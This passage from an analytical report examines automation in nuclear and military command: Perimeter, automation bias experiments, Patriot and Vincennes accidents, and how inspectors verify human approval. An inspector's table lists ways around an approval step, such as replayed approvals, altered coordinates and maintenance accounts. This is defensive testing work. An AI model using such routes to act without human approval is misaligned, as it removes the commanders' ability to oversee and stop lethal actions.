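Someone first had to switch the system on, presumably in a crisis. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether its link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, it passed launch authority to a more junior officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

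According to other published accounts, based largely on interviews with former Soviet officers and engineers, the bunker crew would then have launched command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew over the country, the rockets would have broadcast launch orders to any surviving nuclear forces.

The command rockets only relayed orders and did not authorize them. They were an extreme way to get around a cut telephone line. The sensors and their software were the source of the conclusion that a nuclear weapon had exploded. The link check was the source of a second conclusion, that the leaders were dead, which was weaker because a link can fail for many reasons.

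The transfer of authority is harder to classify. The software controlled who could authorise a launch, but did not authorise one itself. The leaders had set the conditions for the transfer beforehand, much as a ship's captain does by switching on automatic missile defence, and the software determined whether those conditions held. If they were met in the way the leaders imagined, one could say that the leaders had delegated their authority and the software only recorded that the time had come. But the conditions could also have been met in other ways. If a conventional war had cut the link and a Soviet warhead had then exploded by accident, all the conditions would have held even though the leaders were alive and nobody was attacking with nuclear weapons.

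The bunker officer was there to catch such a case. Petrov's example suggests that an officer might have hesitated, but Petrov could check the satellite warning against ground radar and telephone his superiors. The bunker officer would, by definition, have been cut off from his superiors. Public accounts do not establish what other information he had or how freely he could refuse.

### The case for automated retaliation

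Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need a similar system. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less and less time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy the command system before the President could use it. If a machine were sure to retaliate, the enemy would lose that hope and its reason to attack.

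A better argument for a system like Perimeter is that it lets leaders wait. A president who fears losing the ability to retaliate has to consider launching on radar data alone. If retaliation were guaranteed, the president could wait to see whether an ambiguous warning was followed by explosions. Perimeter was designed to detect explosions on the ground, so reflections from clouds could not have triggered it. A system that responds to warnings instead loses this advantage, and one built to respond before hypersonic missiles land might have to work that way.

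The most obvious reply is that the machine may launch by mistake. If a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack are equally bad, automation is worthwhile only if it reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than it increases the yearly chance of a mistaken launch.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a surprise nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that a tenth of that risk comes from the enemy's hope of destroying the command system first. Automation could prevent at most 1 attack in 10,000 years on average, so it would have to add fewer than 1 mistaken launch in the same period. To be 95 per cent confident of such a rate from experience alone, engineers would need about 30,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. They could simulate attacks much faster, but the results would depend on how well the simulations matched a kind of war that nobody has seen.

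For a country with submarines at sea, *d* is probably smaller still, because an enemy who destroys the capital must already expect retaliation. It would make more sense to spend the money on backup links and ways for surviving leaders to take over, since these address the same fear without adding much to *e*. The argument for automation is stronger for a state with a few missiles at known sites and no submarines.

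The speed of automated systems is another problem. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but there would be no such chance to recover from a nuclear exchange. If two rivals both automated retaliation, one system would classify a mistaken launch by the other as a genuine attack.

An enemy might also break into the system, either to set it off or to disable it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series of war games in which officers, officials and academics played out a crisis, some of them able to hack the other side's nuclear command. Many of those who could do this did. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this ability also launched a nuclear attack. A system meant to reassure its owner that retaliation is certain could therefore give an opponent a reason to attack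 it early.

### Does a machine make a threat more believable?

Another argument for automation is that it could make nuclear threats more credible. It is usually irrational to carry out a nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate, so the country under threat may not believe it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer might similarly convince the other country, because fear of retaliation would not stop the computer from launching.

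Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin first vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, people would decide whether to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

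The participants in the first two experiments were members of the public. The second experiment left out a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which made the two threats more alike and the test harder. The participants in the third were members of parliament, who read both versions of the threat in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
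|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Was the automated threat more believable than the human one? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Did it make people less willing to cross Putin's line? | Yes | Perhaps, but the result could be chance | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make people expect more accidents? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

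The public took the automated threat more seriously. In the first experiment, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line after the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent after the human one. The MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39 per cent in both cases, but they were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters.

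Nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten people, which is a weak basis for nuclear policy. Most of the effect on MPs also came from making the threat explicit. Compared with a vague warning, an explicit human threat raised their opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and an automated threat raised it by 0.56. A leader can therefore get about 70 per cent of the effect on MPs by making an explicit threat without automating it.

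The scenario also leaves out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing the other side that the machine is really on. Intelligence agencies confirm this to the study's participants, but real ministers might never get such confirmation. Nobody outside Russia could see whether its software had an override, and Russia would have every reason to build one and deny it. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty about this could weaken the threat.

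The threats had drawbacks for the side that made them. After an explicit threat of either form, the public in the first experiment became more hostile to Russia, more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not clearly strengthen these reactions. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are no reason to adopt such systems, but the results do suggest that a reckless leader might be tempted to adopt them. This is an argument for a treaty, or at least for promises that Russia also makes.

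### AI outside the nuclear system

Shanahan, who ran Project Maven in its early years, thinks automated launch is among the easier dangers to rule out. He worries more about AI in ordinary intelligence, surveillance and planning systems. He argues that the output of these systems will shape nuclear decisions, and that the people deciding may not know AI was involved.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war. A program that searches satellite pictures for targets mislabels a group of fuel lorries as mobile missile launchers. A language model writes a daily summary reporting that launchers have left their bases, and an analyst uses the summary in an assessment of the enemy's intentions. The President reads that the enemy is dispersing its nuclear forces. No part of the nuclear system contains AI, and the President alone decides what to do, so these events comply with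 the wording of the Biden–Xi statement. The 2022 promise might cover the error under "informing", but only if someone had listed the conventional targeting tool as critical.

The early steps in this chain are realistic. Maven already labels objects in pictures, and officials have announced that it will send out fully machine-written intelligence reports. The later steps are more speculative. Nobody has published a case in which an AI error in a conventional system affected a nuclear decision, and Shanahan does not claim to have one.

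The nearest historical case is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators mostly fed it data that confirmed what they already believed about American aggression. Its output contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. VRYAN controlled no weapons and sent no orders, but it influenced how the Soviet Union prepared its forces. The case supports Shanahan's point about influence, but not about unseen influence, because Soviet officials had built the program for this purpose and knew they were using it.

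The danger probably depends on how fast the crisis moves. If a president has ten minutes to respond to a missile warning, that warning has to come from satellites and radars, and the American system looks for confirmation from a second, independent kind of sensor. A bad intelligence summary cannot produce a false radar track, but it could make a president more willing to believe one. In a crisis that lasts for weeks, leaders rely much more on intelligence about what the enemy intends, which no sensor can confirm. Shanahan's argument is therefore strongest for slow crises, which get less attention than fast ones.

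One could object that the argument is too broad, because newspapers, rumours and ambitious officials also influence presidents and nobody regulates them as part of nuclear command. Shanahan partly accepts this objection, since he is as wary of people who dismiss machines on instinct as of people who trust them too readily.

AI can make analysts more likely to all make the same mistake than if they worked separately. Suppose three analysts each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking an exercise for preparations to attack. If they work independently, all three will make the mistake one time in a thousand, so a president has good reason to trust them when they agree. If all three rely on the same summary from the same model, they may all be wrong as often as one time in ten, and their agreement will look just as convincing. Human analysts can also share a source, but usually somebody knows that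 they do.

In 2025 Shanahan judged language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. That judgment may be partly out of date, because models have become more reliable since then, though it is still hard to see why a model reached a particular conclusion. Greater reliability could also worsen the problem of shared errors, because more analysts would use the same model and fewer would check it.

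He also describes a danger that could arise even if the AI works perfectly. If an enemy's AI could reliably find submerged submarines and mobile launchers, a state could lose confidence that its own forces would survive a first strike, and might be tempted to launch early. No rule about that state's own command system could prevent this, because the enemy would control the AI.

Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributed to an assessment supporting nuclear options. This would be easy and is worth doing, but the label will become less informative as the tools spread, until nearly every report carries it and a president learns nothing from it. It would be more useful to tell the president which of the main judgements rest on a single model's output, and whether anyone has reached the same conclusion from the original pictures and reports.

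## What must a person be able to do for approval to count as control?

Approval gives a person control only if that person would probably have refused a wrong recommendation. An officer who approves every recommended strike affects events no more than a program that waits a few seconds and then fires. That officer is still formally in the loop, and the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not specify how to tell whether an approval is a real check.

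### Five conditions

Whether a person can refuse a wrong recommendation depends on five things that an inspector could check.

| The person must | At the bridge | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Have the relevant information, including what the software left out | The commander can see that one report described some vehicles as possibly civilian lorries | Compare the screen with the original reports |
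| Have time to use it | There are minutes to look at new pictures of the column | Time a careful check, then work out how many fit into a shift |
| Understand where the system fails | The commander knows that the classifier does badly in fog | Show the person cases that the software gets wrong |
| Be free to refuse | Rejecting the strike does not harm the officer's career | Compare how superiors treat people who approve and people who refuse |
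| Be able to stop the action once it has begun | The aircraft turn back if buses join the column | Measure how long a stop order takes to work |

Richard and colleagues draw a similar list from research on supervising machines, and add that one person can watch only so many machines at once. They report that the time available to intervene is consistently among the best predictors of how well people take over from automation, and often matters more than experience. But time does not make up for missing information, so an officer with an hour to study a summary still won't find a report that a filter removed.

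Designers often have the software explain its answers to help people understand it, but the evidence that this works is mixed. According to Richard and colleagues, explanations can increase over-reliance if they take effort to follow or merely make an answer sound plausible. People probably learn the system's limits better by practising on its known failures.

A person can lose the freedom to refuse even when no one forbids refusal. If approving a strike takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a busy officer who is unsure will tend to approve. Richard and colleagues want staffs to record each rejection and the reason for it, which would help engineers find faults but would also make rejecting slower than approving. Staffs could reduce this problem by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

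Whether a person can stop an action depends mostly on the weapon. A commander can recall aircraft that are 20 minutes from the target, but not an artillery shell. If nobody can recall the weapon, the other four conditions must be met before anyone fires it.

### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

Campaigners and many scholars usually use the phrase "meaningful human control" for what people should keep when weapons become autonomous, but it has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues report four elements that existing definitions share: trained operators who get clear information, a means of intervening and enough time to use it, a system that tests have shown to be predictable and reliable, and accountability throughout the system's life. Reliability and accountability are duties of the organisation, because an operator cannot provide them while using the system.

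Hepworth and colleagues argue that this standard does not suit war. An operator who must always be able to intervene needs a constant radio link, which the enemy can jam. Waiting for the operator also loses the speed that was the reason for using an autonomous system. They instead propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander gives a machine a mission and limits, much as officers do with subordinates, and the machine works out how to carry out the mission. Kate Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 for instructions that a commander gives in advance, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

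| | Meaningful human control | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Uses only tested systems, with trained operators and clear accountability | States the intent, the limits, the acceptable risk and when the machine must report; answers for the outcome |
| Operator | Watches the system, understands what it is doing and intervenes in time | Has little separate role; someone must answer when the machine asks for a decision outside its limits |

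In their fictional example, a driverless vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander with a recommendation. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to send a request for guidance, but its radio has no signal, and it takes the detour. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway round.

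Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an ambulance it is. On a 40-minute journey the extra 2 percentage points come to 48 seconds, and a good human driver would have done the same. But the vehicle relaxed its own limit when the link failed, which is when a limit matters most. A munition that extended its search area for the same reason could end up over a town. Meaningful human command therefore needs some limits that the machine may trade against each other (preferences) and others that it may never cross (boundaries).

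The comparison with a human subordinate also has a weakness, which Hepworth and colleagues partly accept when they write that mutual trust does not apply to machines. An officer can give a captain broad orders because the captain has the same training, can refuse an unlawful order and may face a court martial for obeying one. None of this is true of a vehicle or a munition, so a commander should give it narrower limits than a person would need.

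### How volume turns approval into a formality

Suppose software produces 1,000 targeting recommendations a day and ten reviewers work eight-hour shifts. Together they have 4,800 minutes, or 4.8 minutes for each recommendation. If 10 per cent of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch 30 per cent of the errors, they approve 70 wrong recommendations every day. Even if they never reject a good recommendation, about 7 per cent of what they approve is wrong, compared with 10 per cent without review.

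Reviewers can miss this many errors without being careless. Suppose a careful check takes 12 minutes, because the reviewer has to open new pictures, read the intelligence file and look for civilians nearby, and that it finds three-quarters of the errors. Ten people can do 400 such checks a day. If they choose those 400 at random and approve the rest without checking them, they catch 30 of every 100 errors.

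| Recommendations a day | Time for each | Share that get a careful check | Wrong | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 minutes | 100% | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 40% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 5,000 | 58 seconds | 8% | 500 | 30 | 470 |
| 24,000 | 12 seconds | 1.7% | 2,400 | 30 | 2,370 |

The reviewers work equally hard in every row and catch the same 30 errors. Only the number of recommendations changes, and by the last row their approval is a formality. That row corresponds to 1,000 recommendations an hour, the capacity Vice Admiral Whitworth claimed for Maven. It leaves less time to review each recommendation than the 20 seconds Israeli officers described for Lavender.

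Reviewers also have less time per recommendation in the busiest hours than the daily average. If ten people cover a whole day in shifts, about three are on duty at once. If half of the 1,000 recommendations arrive during a two-hour attack, each of those three has 43 seconds per recommendation.

Repeated approval can become a habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a radiation therapy machine that kept halting with unhelpful error messages. Operators had to press a key to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and began to do so habitually. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and gave the patient repeated overdoses.

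Better software makes fewer errors but may also make reviewers less alert. If only 1 per cent of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, each reviewer would see one error a day among 99 good recommendations. If the catch rate then fell from 30 to 10 per cent, reviewers would miss nine errors instead of 70. Nearly all of this large improvement would come from the software. A headquarters in this position should rely on evidence of the software's accuracy and stop citing human review as its main safeguard.

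A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are checking recommendations, because approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine, as Richard and colleagues point out. To spend 12 minutes on each of the 1,000 recommendations, a staff needs 25 reviewers, or it can limit the software to 400 recommendations a day. If it can do neither, it should at least give the careful checks to strikes near civilians first instead of choosing which recommendations to check at random.

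### Experiments on automation bias

The 30 per cent catch rate is invented, and experiments give only a rough idea of the real one. In the largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, each had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They had 10 seconds for each of the easier aircraft and 7 for the harder ones. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

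People with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for people with the most. Participants who were better at the task deferred less. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had identified none.

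Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how often deferring is a mistake.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent.

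Those percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Training may explain the gap, but the study cannot show this because the cadets differed from the public in other ways and took the test three years later.

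Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 to 45 per cent of rounds, which suggests that distrust of algorithms is a bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to reject. The cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516.

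The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. The cadets' response was sensible, but the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A supplier that exaggerates its test results could mislead careful officers in the same way.

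For several reasons, the experiments may understate the problem in a real headquarters:

- Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. In Maven's demonstrations the software marks the targets first, so the analyst never forms a separate opinion.
- Each person made ten decisions, not hundreds in a shift.
- The design could not measure whether people notice something that the software has missed.
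- The advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate.

The cadets were also students, not serving officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, but he measured what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions, not whether they catch its mistakes. Stated trust is a poor measure of whether they catch mistakes, because an officer can sincerely distrust a system and still approve its output when tired.

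Bad AI predictions also tend to make experts in other fields perform worse, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by researchers who run studies of this effect. A person checking a bad AI system may therefore get worse results than the same person working alone.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar detects and identifies targets, and a computer manages the missile launches. Breaking Defense reported that two of 11 Patriot launches during the 2003 invasion of Iraq shot down allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

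When a Patriot shot down the Tornado, the batteries were in automatic mode, firing at incoming threats unless a person overrode them. Horowitz and Kahn blame the two accidents partly on the automated tracking and the equipment that distinguishes friendly from enemy aircraft, and partly on an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. After the Tornado was shot down, the Army introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control, but a Patriot still shot down the F-18.

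The crews could override the system, so they formally met one of the five conditions, but they seem to have lacked others. A crew with seconds to act, whose main evidence is a symbol on the screen, can hardly tell that the symbol is wrong. Requiring the crew to press a button before the system fires would not help much, because they would be looking at the same symbol. Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as concluding that with a badly trained crew Patriot becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

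The US Navy's Aegis, which defends ships, is a useful comparison. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, compares the two systems and concludes that organisations can use the same technology quite differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. It also warns that accidents remain possible even when efforts to reduce automation bias succeed.

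### People make mistakes too

Aegis was involved in a worse accident than either Patriot shooting. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and decided the aircraft was hostile. A rule against firing at any aircraft the system labels as civilian would have saved the passengers.

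In both 1988 and 2003, a second, independent source of information and the time to consult it would have helped the crew more than advice to trust their machines less. That advice would have been good in 2003 but badly wrong in 1988.

According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, automating missile defence is appealing because there is sometimes no time for human approval. If a missile will arrive in 50 seconds and a person needs 40 to examine the track, insisting on approval may mean losing the ship. Armed forces have used weapons with autonomous functions, such as Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and the Harpy loitering munition, for decades, according to ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).

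Defenders of these systems argue that people control them beforehand by limiting where, when and against what they may fire. This is a good argument. Setting limits in advance can give people more real control than hurriedly approving an attack, because an officer can work calmly and consult lawyers and maps.

### When limits set in advance are enough

How well prior limits work depends on how many harmless objects the system will meet. Suppose that *r* harmless aircraft enter the area each hour, that automatic mode stays on for *T* hours, and that the system mistakes each of them for a threat with probability *q*. The expected number of wrong engagements is

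*r* × *T* × *q*

If a system wrongly engages one in every 1,000 harmless aircraft it meets, the expected number of errors depends on where and how long it runs in automatic mode. A ship on the open sea that meets one harmless aircraft every ten hours, and uses automatic mode for one hour, can expect 0.0001 wrong engagements. A battery under a busy allied flight path that meets 40 an hour, and uses automatic mode for 24 hours, can expect about one. The software is equally accurate in both places, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether automatic mode is acceptable.

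Limits on place and time are also more reliable than limits on target type. A clock and a position fix can enforce "only in this square, until 15:00", though an enemy may interfere with satellite navigation. A limit such as "only missiles" depends on the classifier, which is the part most likely to be wrong. A limit on the number of shots caps the damage when the classifier fails.

Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from makers of driverless cars, who define in advance the road, weather and speed conditions under which a car may drive itself. They point out that a battlefield is much harder to describe in advance, and that an enemy will look for situations the designers left out. They propose having the system check each high-consequence action against explicit rules before carrying it out. If a separate program does the checking, a classifier or agent that makes a mistake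 cannot relax the rules.

Prior limits are enough when all of the following are true:

- The facts that make the target lawful will not change while the system is active.
- Few civilians or friendly forces can enter the area.
- A person could not add a useful check in the time available.
- The equipment enforces the limits even when it loses its link.

A ship's missile defence at sea usually passes the test. A munition that hunts tanks for an hour on a road closed to civilians might also pass, but it is doubtful that it meets the third point if its operator has a working video link and minutes to look.

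A person should approve each action if the target is a human being, or an object that civilians also use, such as a lorry or a house, because the target's status depends on facts a sensor cannot see. A person should also approve each action when someone has to weigh civilian deaths against military gain for that particular strike, or when the authority belongs to one person, as with nuclear weapons. In all these cases, approval is worth having only if the five conditions hold.

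An air defense battery under a busy flight path may have too little time for a person to review targets and too much friendly traffic to fire automatically. Its commander can ask for the aircraft to take another route, or keep automatic mode off and accept that more enemy missiles may get through.

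## How can anyone check which functions a system performs?

A manual or a contract shows what a component's makers intended it to do. An inspector can find out what it does in service by comparing its inputs with its outputs, changing the input to see what else changes, and trying to make the system act without permission. These checks apply the earlier tests of content, counterfactual and authority to real equipment, and many of them do not require access to the code.

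### Accounting for every message

A digital signature shows that nobody has altered a message since its sender signed it. The sender's equipment reduces the message to a hash and signs the hash. A hash is a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the message at all. The recipient's equipment computes the hash again from the message it received and checks it against the signature.

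A recipient can check signatures only on messages that arrive. A relay that discarded one report in ten, or delayed others by an hour, would pass every signature check.

Sequence numbers reveal most losses. If the drone operator numbers each report to the brigade and number 43 arrives right after number 41, number 42 is lost or late. The number has to be inside the signed part of the message, or a faulty relay could renumber the reports and hide the gap. Each recipient also needs a separate series, or a report meant for someone else would look like a loss.

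If the relay drops the latest report, or all of them, the recipient sees no gap in the report numbers. The sender can make such losses detectable by transmitting a signed line test every minute with the number of the last report sent. If a minute passes without a test, the recipient knows that something is wrong with the link. A signed time of sending reveals delays, provided that the clocks at both ends agree.

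A signed acknowledgement from the recipient's equipment shows that a message arrived, but not that anyone has read it. If no acknowledgement arrives, either the message or the acknowledgement may have been lost. The sender should repeat the message under its original number, so that a battery that receives the same call for fire twice does not fire twice.

Inspectors can also send test messages and compare what arrives with what they sent. If a relay drops 1 per cent of messages at random, 300 test messages have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one loss. The relay must be unable to distinguish the tests from real traffic, or it might handle them better. Recipients need to recognise the tests before anyone acts on them, so inspectors could send a list of the tests' message numbers by another route. Even then, test messages about lorries would never expose a relay that drops only reports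 about boats.

### Auditing what a filter discards

The evidence of what a filter does is in the reports it rejects. In the earlier example, a filter rejected about 9,900 of a day's 10,000 reports, including an urgent one that random samples of the rejected reports would rarely have included.

Staff can test the filter more efficiently by writing 60 urgent reports about invented events and feeding them into the traffic. If the filter catches all 60, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of reports like these. It is difficult, however, to write reports that resemble emergencies nobody has thought of. Staff must also withdraw the planted reports before a commander sends troops in response to them.

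A second filter can help to estimate how many urgent reports both filters missed. Suppose one filter finds 16 urgent reports, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. If the filters make their mistakes independently, the estimated total is

16 × 15 / 12 = 20

Together, the two filters found 19 different reports, so they probably missed about one. But filters trained on the same past emergencies tend to miss the same reports, which would make this estimate too low.

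When something happens that nobody at headquarters expected, staff can also search the discarded messages for a report that would have warned them. This finds the errors that mattered most, but only after the damage is done.

A program that ranks reports doesn't openly discard any, so an inspector has to learn what moves a report up or down the list. Suppose the program ranks a report of boats on trailers 140th out of 200. The inspector saves the whole queue and the exact version of the program, then reruns the program on that queue with one change to the report. If changing the sender from an allied battalion to an American one moves the report up to 12th, the program is ranking senders as well as events. If replacing "boats" with "bridging equipment" also moves it up to 12th, the program has probably not learned that boats can carry troops across a river.

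A program that uses a language model may give different results for identical input, so the inspector should first rerun the unaltered queue, perhaps 20 times. If the report's rank varies between 120th and 160th in those runs, a move to 150th after an alteration is within the normal variation, but a move to 12th is evidence that the alteration affected the ranking.

Testing agents requires a more elaborate version of this method. Richard and colleagues describe tools that record every model response, search result and tool output during a run. Testers can then replay the run with the recorded responses, altering one item at a time. They can also change only the contents of the agent's memory and compare the results with those of an agent that has no memory. But the recording only contains responses to queries the agent made in the original run, so testers will have no response to replay if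 an altered input leads the agent to query a different satellite.

Rerunning the software also cannot reveal an option that it never generates. An inspector can look for such options by giving the same problem to a team of planners who work without the software. If they regularly propose blowing up the bridge and the software never does, the inspector has found an omission that would not appear in any log.

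### Can the system act without a person?

The best evidence that software cannot authorise a strike is that it lacks the means to do so. Suppose a missile launcher accepts only orders signed with a key on the brigade commander's card. A planning program that cannot use the card can draft any order, but the launcher will reject it. This limit fails if the commander leaves the card in the reader after use, because the program could then sign its own orders. The inspector has to find out where the keys are and which programs can use them, which is much easier than predicting everything the planning program might write.

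Inspectors should also try to get round the approval, with a simulator in place of the weapon.

| The inspector's attempt | What it means if the simulated weapon fires |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the approver's screen and wait | The software treats silence as consent |
| Send yesterday's approval again | Approvals do not expire |
| Change the coordinates after approval | The approval is not tied to a target |
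| Approve one strike in a list of ten and see how many go ahead | One approval covers strikes the officer did not examine |
| Send the order from a maintenance or training account | There is a route that bypasses the approver |

If an inspector gets the system to act even once without the approval its manual describes, that proves it can. Failure at every attempt is weaker evidence, because the inspector may have missed a way to do it. That evidence is more convincing if one small, separate program makes the final check, since engineers can examine all of its code.

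Richard and colleagues propose rule checks, and in some designs engineers formally verify the rules before deployment. This works for precise rules, such as one requiring a valid signature for the specific target, but nobody has a reliable way to translate "stay within the commander's intent" into such a rule.

Logs show what a system did in service. For each strike, a useful log would contain the input, the options the software displayed, the options it generated but did not display, the version of the model, the approver's name and the time of each step. A separate computer should write the log, because a faulty program may record its own actions wrongly. If each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, altering or removing an entry from the middle leaves hashes that no longer match. Someone who controls the computer could still recalculate all the hashes, so an outside auditor should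 keep copies of the latest one.

The simplest use of a log is to compare totals. If the launchers fired 412 missiles and the log records 409 approvals, three launches have no recorded approval and need to be explained.

A log gives less evidence of how carefully an officer checked a decision before approving it. Approving a complicated strike in four seconds strongly suggests that nobody checked it, but an officer who took two minutes may not have checked it either. Testing the officers and the software together gives better evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends such tests in conditions close to real use, including with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also recommends simulated attacks on the software, to show how both the system and its operators respond.

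### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

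| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that this rate would cause at 1,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | 100 a day |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every ten days |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the trials alone do not show that. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would then need about 47,000 trials to support a rate below 1 in 10,000.

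If each trial takes five minutes, 30,000 trials take 104 days of continuous testing. Simulations are faster, but they support claims about the battlefield only as far as they resemble it. Running 300 scenarios 100 times each is also not the same as running 30,000 independent trials, because more runs will not reveal that the software cannot handle fog if none of the scenarios includes it. An enemy will also look for the conditions in which the system fails and create them.

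The system must also stay the same. If a developer retrains the model on day 60, testers have to start again or give a good reason why the earlier trials still count.

Long tasks need very reliable steps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99 per cent of the time, independently, completes the whole task only about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). To complete it 99 per cent of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.95 per cent of the time. Showing that one step is this reliable takes about 6,000 trials without an error, so testing all 20 steps separately takes about 120,000. Testing the whole task takes only about 300 error-free runs, but they cover only the paths the agent took.

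The 82 per cent figure is a guide rather than a prediction, because a later step may catch an earlier mistake, and an agent that makes one mistake may be more likely to make others.

### Why test results for agents may not carry over

The statistics assume that the system in the field is the one the testers examined. Richard and colleagues studied how far this holds for AI agents in command and control. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO military bodies, and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. They identified eight assumptions that these practices make about the system under test, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

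| Established tests assume that | Why an agent may break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack look like the same kind of action |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses its sources while it is running |
| The set of connected tools and databases stays fixed | New tools and subagents can join after certification |
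| Repeated trials are draws from one stable process | A small difference at an early step can change every later one |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | The agent's memory alters its behaviour without a new software version |
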